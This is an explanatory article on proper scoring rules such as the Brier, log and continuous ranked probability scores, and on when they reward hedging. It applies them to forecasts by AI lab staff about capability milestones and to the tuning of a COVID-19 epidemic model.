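# Scoring AI lab staff's probability forecasts of capability milestones, and whether the scores reward hedging when few questions have resolved

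## Probability forecasts, proper scoring rules and what hedging means

A probability forecast expresses how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 100%. For example, the US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965, according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. People who work at AI laboratories make the same kind of forecast when they say how likely it is that an AI system will reach some capability by some date. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule converts the stated probability into a score, and a forecaster's scores are added up to form a track record.

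Forecasters respond to how they are scored, and those who know the formula can report the probability they think will score best, even if it differs from what they believe. Meteorologists and statisticians developed proper scoring rules to address this problem. Under these rules, an honest report has the best expected score. An expected score is an average over all possible outcomes, but a person with five or ten resolved forecasts has seen only one set of outcomes.

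### From a remark to a question

If an AI lab employee gives a 70% chance that a system will have some capability by the end of next year, nobody can score that forecast without a test and an exact date. The test specifies the task or benchmark, the pass mark, who runs the system and how much human help it may have. A forecast question with such a test and date is a milestone question, which someone can later resolve as yes or no. It has no score until it resolves. A milestone question can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but normally can't resolve no until the deadline itself, so questions that resolve early almost always resolve yes.

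We also need to define the 70%, and we can do so in terms of betting. Wilks describes a check, dating back to the meteorologist Ed Epstein in 1966, of whether the forecaster would be equally comfortable on either side of a bet at the stated odds. Someone who really believes 70% should be as willing to buy as to sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is yes.

### The Brier score and the log score

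The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau, whose 1950 paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here.

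The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For 70% it comes to −ln 0.7 = 0.36 on a yes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 on a no. It has no upper limit: a forecaster who gave 0% to the thing that happened scores infinity. The forecasting platform Metaculus derives all its scores from this rule, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has a good illustration of how steep it gets. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. (Metaculus, like many others, flips the sign so that higher is better. Nothing of substance depends on this.)

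### Why honesty has the best expected score

Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and r the probability that they report. By their own lights, the answer will be yes with probability p, for a Brier score of (1 − r)², and no with probability 1 − p, for a score of r². The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², and this equals

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

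The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on the event's uncertainty. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. So the best report is r = p, and any other report worsens the expected score by exactly (r − p)².

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

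The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), whose derivative with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)). The derivative is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the expected score is lowest at r = p. For forecasts of a date or quantity, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, is strictly proper.

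The table shows the scores a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect from reporting different probabilities. The last column uses a "naive" rule, for which higher scores are better.

| Report | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier | Expected log | Expected naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
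| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

Hedging means reporting a more moderate probability than one believes, such as 50% or 60% here. Reporting 80% or more would be exaggerating.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but it penalises small departures from a forecaster's actual belief only weakly. Shading a 70% belief down to 60% worsens the expected score by 0.01, while the outcome of that one question moves the honest forecaster's score by 0.40. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the same figure for a ten-point error and points out that the expected score is flat around its best value. A forecaster with an outside reason to shade a forecast by ten points can therefore do so with little effect on their expected score.

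The naive rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the right answer. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), or (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the expected score is highest at r = 100% when p is above one half and at r = 0 when p is below one half. Metaculus illustrates this with the roll of a die. Someone who knows that a six has a chance of 1/6 expects a score of 0.72 from reporting that chance, 0.80 from reporting 5%, and 0.83 from reporting 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson show the same problem in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* for the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which equals one minus the naive score.

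Small fixes to a proper scoring rule can also make it improper. The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, capped log scores at ten to avoid infinite values. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the cap makes the score improper. Once a forecaster gives an outcome a probability below about 1 in 22,000, lowering it further doesn't increase the penalty if the outcome occurs, so they may as well say zero.

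### Any number of questions

Suppose the same person answers twenty questions, with beliefs p₁, p₂ and so on, and reports r₁, r₂ and so on. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total Brier score is the sum of (rᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the twenty questions. Each report appears only in its own question's term, so the person minimizes the expected total by reporting their belief on every question. The same reports minimize the expected average score, which is the expected total divided by twenty.

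This argument holds even if the questions are not independent, which matters because one new model could settle several AI milestones at once. A sum or average of proper scores never rewards hedging in expectation, whether there are fifty questions or one. Bracher and colleagues recommend sums and averages for this reason.

The argument assumes fixed weights. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, and illustrates why with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. If the average stopped on the day of resolution, the early days would count for more whenever the answer was yes, and a forecaster could score better by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus includes the days after resolution in the average,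 with a score of zero.

Dividing by something that depends on the outcomes also breaks the argument, and here the number of questions does matter. Forecasters often quote a Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of their Brier score to that of a reference forecast. A common reference is the share of questions that resolved yes, which nobody knows in advance. In the smallest case, a forecaster believes that each of two independent questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes. If both resolve the same way, the reference forecast is perfect, so its Brier score is zero and the skill score is undefined. The skill score is therefore defined only when one question resolves yes and the other no. Either question is equally likely to be the no, so the forecaster's best report is 50% for each, despite believing 90%. Murphy, a meteorologist who studied these scores in 1973, found that the incentive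 to hedge is usually modest for a skill score computed over a collection of forecasts. It shrinks as the collection grows, until the score is approximately strictly proper at 100 forecasts or more, far more than the ten resolved milestones a forecaster might have.

Hedging can be rewarded even under a plain Brier or log score. In a small sample, it may win by luck. If the right probability is 70%, the answer is still no three times in ten, and a forecast of 50% then gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the honest forecast's 0.49. A rule may also penalize errors of the same size differently. Under the log score, when the right probability is 70%, saying 50% adds 0.08 to the expected penalty, while saying 90% adds 0.15. Hedging can also help when the reward depends on something other than the score, such as finishing first. MacKay was leading his department's football forecasting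 tournament in 2010 with a few games to go, and he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to protect his lead.

### Calibration and honest uncertainty

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster says 70% on a hundred questions, about seventy of them resolve yes. Brier checked this on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

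A good average score takes more than calibration, and MacKay sets out the standard way of splitting a Brier score to show what else goes into it. Group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group, write q for the stated probability and g for the share of questions that resolved yes, and write f for the share of yes answers overall. Then, with larger groups weighing more in the averages,

average Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (g − f)² + average of (q − g)²

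The first term measures how unpredictable the events were, and the forecaster cannot change it. The term in (g − f)² rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The last term penalizes poor calibration.

If half of all the questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster sorts the questions into two equal groups, answers 90% for one and 10% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster gets a credit of 0.16 for the sorting and scores 0.09. If the second forecaster hedges by reporting 70% and 30% instead, the credit stays at 0.16, but the calibration penalty rises from zero to 0.04 and the score rises to 0.13. The penalty is the (r − p)² term from the proof, calculated here from observed frequencies.

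Only a long record of forecasts can reveal excessive caution. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of five independent questions, and 70% is exactly right, all five will still resolve yes about 17% of the time, which looks the same as excessive caution.

Hedging is also easy to confuse with honest uncertainty. Suppose two people at the same laboratory both say 60% on the same question. One believes 60%, while the other believes 85% but reports less because colleagues remember a confident miss. Their scores will be identical, and nobody can distinguish them by applying a formula to the reports, because only the forecasters know what they believe. Over many questions, the events a hedger puts at 60% might happen 85% of the time, but so might those of someone who was sincerely unsure and knew more than they realised. Someone who sincerely believes 60% should say 60%, and a proper rule gives them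 no reason to sound surer. Brier's paper has a worked example in which it rains on three days out of ten. On the scale used here, a forecaster who could not tell wet days from dry ones would have scored 0.21 by giving a 30% chance of rain every day, and 0.30 by giving 0%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, but their beliefs can be wrong. If events that someone believes are 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, reporting 80% will improve their average score from 0.25 to 0.22, and the gain will persist as more questions resolve. In *Equitability revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) class this kind of shift towards the observed frequency as hedging. This seems right for a forecaster who still believes 90%. But someone who has studied their own record and concluded that their forecasts are too high no longer believes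 90%, so the lower number is their honest forecast.

### Where the word comes from

Meteorologists gave hedging its technical sense. Brier's 1950 paper already uses the word, in quotation marks, alongside "playing the system". He complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. He proposed his own score as a remedy, and warned that a forecaster who tried to beat it by forecasting only probabilities of zero or one would only fool himself.

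Murphy and Epstein published a short note in 1967 with "hedging" in its title. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* compares two statements from that note. The first is that a meteorologist's probabilities should express true beliefs, without hedging. The second is that a meteorologist under a particular scoring system can and should be expected to hedge for the best possible score. Jolliffe traces the second statement to a panel discussion that a meteorological journal reported in 1952, most likely the December 1951 discussion in Allen, Brier and colleagues (1952), *Panel Discussion on Forecast Verification*. The two statements can both hold if the score is proper, because forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

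In the forecasting literature, "hedging" covers more than caution. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) uses it for any difference between a forecaster's judgement and forecast, in either direction. Jolliffe and Stephenson can therefore write of hedging a forecast to 0 or 1, which in ordinary English would be the opposite of a hedge. Using "hedging" only for shifts towards the middle and "exaggerating" for shifts towards certainty avoids this confusion. Forecasters do both. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a 1972 survey of National Weather Service forecasters, which received 689 replies. About half said they were influenced by their impressions of how the public read rain probabilities. Some of these shifted their forecasts towards a flat yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain.

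## What lab staff have put on record, and how much of it can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a probability and a test that an outsider could apply. Nearly all of the best-known forecasts by people at AI companies have a date, but few have a probability, and even fewer have such a test.

### Forecasts with a probability

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come closest. On 4 May 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter *Import AI*, he gave a chance of about 60% that AI systems would be doing AI research without people by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027 (Clark, 2026).

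If the 30% means "by the end of 2027", both forecasts are easy to score. If the milestone arrives by then, the 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the 60% gets 0.16. If it arrives during 2028, the scores are 0.09 and 0.16, and if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, they are 0.09 and 0.36. The two forecasts also imply that if 2027 ends without the milestone and Clark has learned nothing else, he should give it a 30 in 70 chance, or 43%, of arriving in 2028.

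The weakest part of Clark's forecast is its definition of the milestone, which changes during the essay. Early on, the milestone is a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". By the end, it is a frontier model that can train a new version of itself. Experts could agree that the first had been reached without anyone testing it, while the second seems to require a company to demonstrate it. The probability also changes, from "60%+" to "~60%". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him that same week as saying "more likely than not", which would fit 51% or 75%. If the question resolved "no", those forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.56.

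Two weeks later, in a lecture that HAI Lab (2026) hosted at Oxford on 20 May, Clark predicted that AI systems would be able to design their own successors in December 2028. The text of the lecture, which Clark (2026) printed in *Import AI 458*, contains no probabilities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which drew on the Guardian's report, repeated the prediction without qualification. If the answer is no, scoring that version as a 100% forecast would give Clark a 1, while his earlier probability would give him 0.36.

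Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as giving a probability of "100%" to AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If he were wrong, he would receive an infinite penalty under the log score, but he named no way of measuring the combined intelligence of all humans.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

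In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about its model Claude Opus 4.6, mainly whether it could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on these answers when it concluded that the model could not automate AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the questions in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

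The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who believed 1% and one who believed 49% had to tick the same box. If the event didn't happen in that time, the first belief would score 0.0001 and the second 0.24, but their recorded answers were identical. Neither employee was hedging, because the form didn't let them be more precise. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

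Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's account is more accurate. One of the five never answered the question directly, and the other 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic told METR that the person who gave no direct answer "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

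Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought this could push answers downwards, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, but the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think the pressure was strong. The survey's wording also favoured lower answers. Its introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether stricter safety requirements applied, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Nobody had promised to score the answers with a proper scoring rule, which would have given staff at least some reason to resist these influences.

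The three months ended in the spring of 2026. By late April METR knew of no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science, which suggests the answer is no. That doesn't resolve the question, because nobody had specified what an AI system must do to count as an entry-level researcher. Clark described colleagues who had stopped writing code and now managed the model's work. Whether that means the model had taken over a junior job depends on the missing definition.

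### Dates without probabilities

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government recommendations for its AI policy. In the accompanying blog post, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The post cited an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ryan Greenblatt compared the texts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, and found the essay more cautious. Amodei had written that such AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The formal submission also used "could".

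Greenblatt then tried to make the prediction falsifiable. From Amodei's description he inferred three abilities: automating almost all AI research, automating almost all remote scientific work at most companies in most fields, and automating the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously have none of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. He doesn't specify how to judge it if a system has only one of the three. He says AI research is the ability that company staff could check most easily.

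Greenblatt also had to guess the probability Anthropic meant. Some of its phrases sounded to him like more than 50% and others like 25% or so, and he settled on about 50%. His own forecast was 6%, which will score 0.004 if the answer is no and 0.88 if it is yes. Anthropic will score 0.25 either way at 50%, but at 25% it would score 0.06 on a no and 0.56 on a yes. Its score therefore depends heavily on a number that an outsider chose for it.

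In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn, Greenblatt thought the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. In May 2026, Clark wrote that Claude produced most of the code at Anthropic. The forecast can't be settled without deciding whose code counts, and whether throwaway scripts count as much as code that goes into a product.

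Clark's Oxford lecture has five dated predictions about the world:

- November 2026: AI is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to scientific progress and to the risk of bioweapons.
- April 2027: people and an AI system together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize.
- November 2027: companies that run without people earn tens of millions of dollars.
- April 2028: two-legged robots begin to do useful work alongside tradespeople.
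- December 2028: AI systems can design their own successors.

The date for the biology prediction has just passed. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes Claude designing small proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in drug design that usually takes a specialist weeks or months. This supports the scientific half of the prediction but isn't evidence about the bioweapons half. A generous judge would probably call the whole prediction true, but might have done so in May, when Clark made it. The Nobel prediction may take decades to resolve, because a prize can come that long after a discovery. The prediction about companies does include a number, although Asharq Al-Awsat reported "millions" where Clark's text has tens of millions.

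OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg in early 2025 that artificial general intelligence would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, according to Gizmodo. Later that year the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as an internal goal for automated AI research and added that the dates might be quite wrong. Redwood Research quotes him and notes that it is unclear how far this is a prediction. OpenAI had also set September 2026 as the target for an automated "research intern". A goal can be ambitious on purpose, so missing one is weak evidence of bad forecasting. For Google DeepMind, Clark found only the position that companies should automate alignment research "when feasible", which gives no date or probability.

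### Why "91% of staff" is not a 91% forecast

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and a sample of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The 91% is a share of people, so we can infer little from it about how sure any of them is.

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that 1,334 employees from all departments responded between 9 and 12 August. They considered eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any business would use it. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The US adults had that option, and 12 to 21% chose it, depending on the question; the analysis excluded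 those answers.

If people answer "by 2030" whenever they think it more likely than not, the survey result only places their average probability between about 46% and 96%. The average would be 54% if the 91% who gave that answer all put the probability at 55% and the other 9% all put it at 45%. It would be 94% if the 91% put it at 99% and the rest at 40%. The difference would matter for a score, because if 2030 ends with no such discovery, a forecast of 54% scores 0.29 and a forecast of 91% scores 0.83.

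A company that wants forecasts has to ask each person a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this will have happened by 31 December 2030?" and keep every answer with its date, so that it can score the same people later. It should also decide in advance whether to score the people or their average forecast. Suppose half the staff say 50%, the other half say 90%, and the event happens. Their individual Brier scores average 0.13, but the average forecast of 70% scores a better 0.09. The difference is the variance of the answers, which is never negative, so a company that publishes only the score of its average forecast will look at least as accurate as its employees are on average.

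The survey also asked respondents what share of their own working time AI would be able to cover by 2030. Staff said 75% on average and US workers 28%. Each person forecast this quantity as a single figure with no range, so these answers don't show how uncertain they were either.

| Forecast | Probability given | Test | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, early 2025: artificial general intelligence by January 2029 | "Probably" | None | Open |
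| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by early 2027 | None | Greenblatt supplied one | Open until July 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | None | Unclear whose code | Date passed, no agreed answer |
| Pachocki, 2025: automated AI research by March 2028 | None | Loose | Open |
| 16 Anthropic staff, early 2026: model replaces a junior researcher | "<50%" | No pass mark | Date passed, probably no |
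| Clark, 4 May 2026: AI builds its successor by the end of 2028 | About 60% | Two versions | Open |
| Clark, 20 May 2026: five dated predictions | None | Loose | One date passed |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff, August 2026: Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | None | "Nobel-level" | Open |

### Two statements rewritten as questions

Clark's forecast about successors could become a milestone question like this:

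> Will an AI system train its own successor without human help by 31 December 2028? At the start, the system must score at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best public model of a year earlier. People may supply computers, data and one written instruction, and may stop the run, but may not otherwise step in. The successor must score higher than the original. An outside evaluator with access to the logs must confirm this by 31 March 2029. Otherwise the answer is no.

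The index combines more than 40 benchmarks, and Clark used it in his lecture. The last sentence of the question means that a true yes will resolve as no if a company reaches the milestone in secret. Cancelling the question when nobody confirms a yes would be worse, because the question would then count only if the answer was yes. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r would expect a Brier score of p(1 − r)², which is lowest at r = 100% whatever p is, so every forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate.

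The survey item about a Nobel-level discovery needs a judge:

> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system have made a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine as important as a typical Nobel-winning one? The AI must have supplied the central idea and the analysis. People may have posed the problem and done the laboratory work. Nine Nobel laureates with no financial tie to an AI company will decide by majority vote before July 2031. A national academy of sciences will choose them before forecasting opens.

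This question is stricter than the one Anthropic asked, because an AI system could be capable of such a discovery before it makes one. An employee who gave 90% to the capability might give 60% to the event, so the old answers don't carry over to the new question. Using a panel avoids waiting for the real prize, but it means relying on the panel's judgement.

Both questions would be more informative with several deadlines, such as the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. Each person would then describe a spread of possible dates, as Clark began to do with his 30% and 60%.

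### Whether staff should forecast better than outsiders

Staff have information that outsiders lack. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) made this public in October. Anthropic also has internal research tests and monitoring results that it shares with METR but not with the public. Inside information should help most with forecasts a few months ahead, because the next model may already exist inside the company, and less with forecasts for 2028 or 2030. Clark wrote that his forecast for 2028 rested mainly on public information, such as research papers and released products. In the August survey, staff and US adults also held similar views of what AI could already do, and differed mainly about the future.

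Staff can also influence the outcomes they forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete as of 6 October. The forecast scores 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. But Anthropic chose the target, did the work and judged the result, so a good score would partly measure its effort. Companies also decide when to release or announce a model, which Greenblatt warns could delay any public verdict on powerful AI.

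Lab staff may have reasons to overstate progress or to understate it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and employees who own shares may gain if investors expect rapid progress. In the survey of 16 staff, respondents had a reason to give low estimates, because a high estimate of the model's abilities could have triggered stricter safety requirements. A single correction for "insider optimism" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two surveys.

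The people who speak in public are also not typical of the staff. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as 2027, though he thought many others there expected it only somewhat later. Surveys reach more people, but one covered only 16, and Anthropic did not weight the 1,334 responses to another to match its workforce.

Knowing a technology well doesn't make someone calibrated about it. METR has run randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, and that experience makes it doubt that staff give calibrated answers about how AI affects their own work. It has especially strong doubts when staff who have spent little time with a new model have to judge the most it could do.

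Clark's newsletters, Anthropic's two surveys and METR's review don't contain a scored record of staff forecasts. Researchers have scored forecasts by mixed panels of experts, but those scores don't separate out lab staff. The best comparison so far is between Anthropic and Greenblatt, an outsider, and it hasn't resolved yet. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt extended METR's trend and projected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time. According to Clark, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by May, so progress was ahead of Greenblatt's projection. But Greenblatt also worked out the pace that Anthropic's forecast would need. On that path, by September 2026 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take many months, and by December it would have almost fully automated research engineering.

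## Applying the score used to tune epidemic models to AI quantities

People at AI companies forecast yes-or-no events and also numbers, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year, a company's revenue, or the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete. Turning a numerical forecast into one milestone question discards most of its information. If the question is whether the best score will pass 80%, results of 81% and 99% count the same. Epidemiologists face this problem when they forecast daily deaths, and many use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

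### From thresholds to distances

A forecaster who gives a full distribution for a benchmark result also gives, for every threshold x, a probability F(x) that the result will be x or lower. When the result y arrives, it settles all of these yes-or-no forecasts at once, and each gets a Brier score. The CRPS adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for thresholds x at or above the result y and 0 for thresholds below it. The statistician Gneiting describes the CRPS as an integral of Brier scores and says its origins are unclear, with possible sources from 1976, 1977 and 1985. The CRPS is proper because the Brier score is proper, so an honest F(x) gives the best expected score at every threshold and therefore the best expected total.

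Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third chance each to results of 30, 40 and 60, and the result is 50. For thresholds between 30 and 40, the forecast gave a 1/3 probability that the result would be below the threshold. It was above, so the Brier score is 1/9 at each threshold, which adds 1.11 over the ten points. Between 40 and 50, the probability was 2/3 and the result was still above the threshold, which adds 4.44. Between 50 and 60, the probability was 2/3 and the result was below the threshold, which adds 1.11. The CRPS is the sum, 6.67.

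Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give an equivalent formula that uses only distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. In the example, a draw misses the result by 13.33 on average. Two draws also differ by 13.33 on average, counting the one-in-three chance that they coincide. Subtracting half of the second average from the first gives 13.33 − 6.67, which is again 6.67.

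The score is the average distance between draws from the forecast and the result, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Without the subtraction, forecasters would get their best expected score by putting all their probability on their median, which would hide their uncertainty. The subtraction makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. This formula requires a forecast with a finite mean, so it can't score a forecast of a date that leaves some probability on "never".

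When a forecast is a single number, the two draws are always the same and the CRPS is the absolute error. If someone predicts 62% and the result is 82%, their score is 20 percentage points. The CRPS therefore has the same units as the quantity, and it can score people who gave one number, as Anthropic's staff did in August 2026, on the same scale as people who gave a distribution. As Bracher and colleagues point out, the absolute error rewards people for reporting their median, so a survey that will use it should ask for the median.

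For counts, such as deaths, the integral becomes a sum over whole numbers, and the usual name is the ranked probability score.

### Tuning a COVID-19 model

In *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022) used this score and six others to choose one setting in a model of COVID-19 in England. The model moves people through six states: susceptible, exposed, infectious, pending (no longer infectious, but not yet recovered or dead), recovered and dead. The setting controls how much the rate of infectious contact can change from week to week. The model can't follow real turns in the epidemic if the setting is too low, and it follows noise if the setting is too high.

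They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions and calls to the NHS 111 telephone line between 24 March and 31 December 2020, using seven values of the setting. They then used each fitted model to forecast daily deaths for the next 21 days and averaged the scores over those days. Fitting produces many plausible sets of parameters, called posterior samples, and the results below come from simulations using all of them. Lower is better in every column except the last, where the ideal is 1.

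| Setting | Ranked probability score | Log score | Spherical score | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 696.8 | 9.62 | −0.001 | 16.88 |
| 0.001 | 181.7 | 7.31 | −0.024 | 1.58 |
| 0.0025 | 393.5 | 9.20 | −0.005 | 15.46 |
| 0.005 | 123.2 | 6.99 | −0.025 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 122.7 | 6.95 | −0.025 | 2.37 |
| 0.025 | 50.1 | 6.08 | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 74.2 | 6.20 | −0.058 | 0.28 |

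Moore and colleagues chose 0.025, which had the lowest ranked probability score (50.1 deaths per day), log score and squared error. The spherical and quadratic scores, which depend on the probability given to the exact count and not on how near the forecast came, were lowest at 0.05. All of these rules are proper, but they gave different best values. Moore and colleagues consider the differences on the spherical and quadratic scores small (0.006 and 0.001). The squared error was almost ten times larger at 0.05, which supports their choice.

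They also tried simulating from only the average of the parameter samples, which ignores uncertainty about the parameters. At 0.025 this raised the ranked probability score from 50.1 to 124.2. At 0.05 the score was 0.000, which should mean a perfect forecast, but the forecast's mean was off by roughly 1,000 deaths a day. The zero is almost certainly a numerical fault, and choosing the lowest score without looking at the forecast would have selected it.

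### A diagnostic for caution

The last column of the table is the normalised squared error, which is the squared distance between the result and the forecast's mean, divided by the forecast's variance. If the mean and variance are both right, it averages 1. Values above 1 suggest the forecast was too narrow, and values below 1 suggest it was too wide. The winning forecast got 0.34, so by this measure its stated standard deviation was about 1.7 times what its errors justified. Moore and colleagues call the forecast over-cautious, but they prefer that to over-confidence, which they think does more damage to decisions.

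This diagnostic is improper. If lower values earned a better score, a forecaster could bring it as close to zero as they liked by stating a large enough spread. Rewarding values near 1 doesn't fix this. Suppose someone believes that a result will be about 70, with a standard deviation of 10. An honest report has an expected value of 1, but so does a report centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 31.6, because the extra width offsets the deliberate error. Moore and colleagues accept that the measure is improper and recommend it alongside proper scores, because most proper scores don't show whether a bad forecast was too narrow or too wide. That seems reasonable as long as forecasters' bonuses don't depend on the diagnostic.

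The significance of the 0.34 depends on how many independent tests the 21 days provide. If the errors were normal and independent from day to day, a forecast with exactly the right spread would score 0.34 or less under 1% of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 21 days would amount to one test, and the same forecast would score that low 44% of the time. The effective number of tests is somewhere between 1 and 21, probably closer to 1, because a forecast that misjudges an epidemic's growth on 1 January will usually be wrong in the same direction for weeks.

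### From a model setting to a person

The formula applies unchanged to people's forecasts, because it needs only a distribution and a result, whether the distribution came from a simulation or an employee. Moore and colleagues could not score estimates of the virus's reproduction number, because nobody observes it directly. Similarly, the formula can score forecasts of benchmark results and revenue, but it can't score forecasts of "how close AI is to automating research" until someone defines how to measure it.

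A model setting can't hedge to protect a reputation, though, and researchers can inspect how raising it from 0.025 to 0.05 changes the forecast. They can also rerun the model from other starting dates. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, did this with five types of model, making weekly forecasts for 51 weeks in six US states. Moore and colleagues used one starting date and chose the setting on the same 21 days for which they reported its score, so 50.1 probably overstates how well the setting performs. Their scores also vary erratically as the setting rises, from 697 to 182 and back up to 394, which is another reason not to conclude much from a single three-week period.

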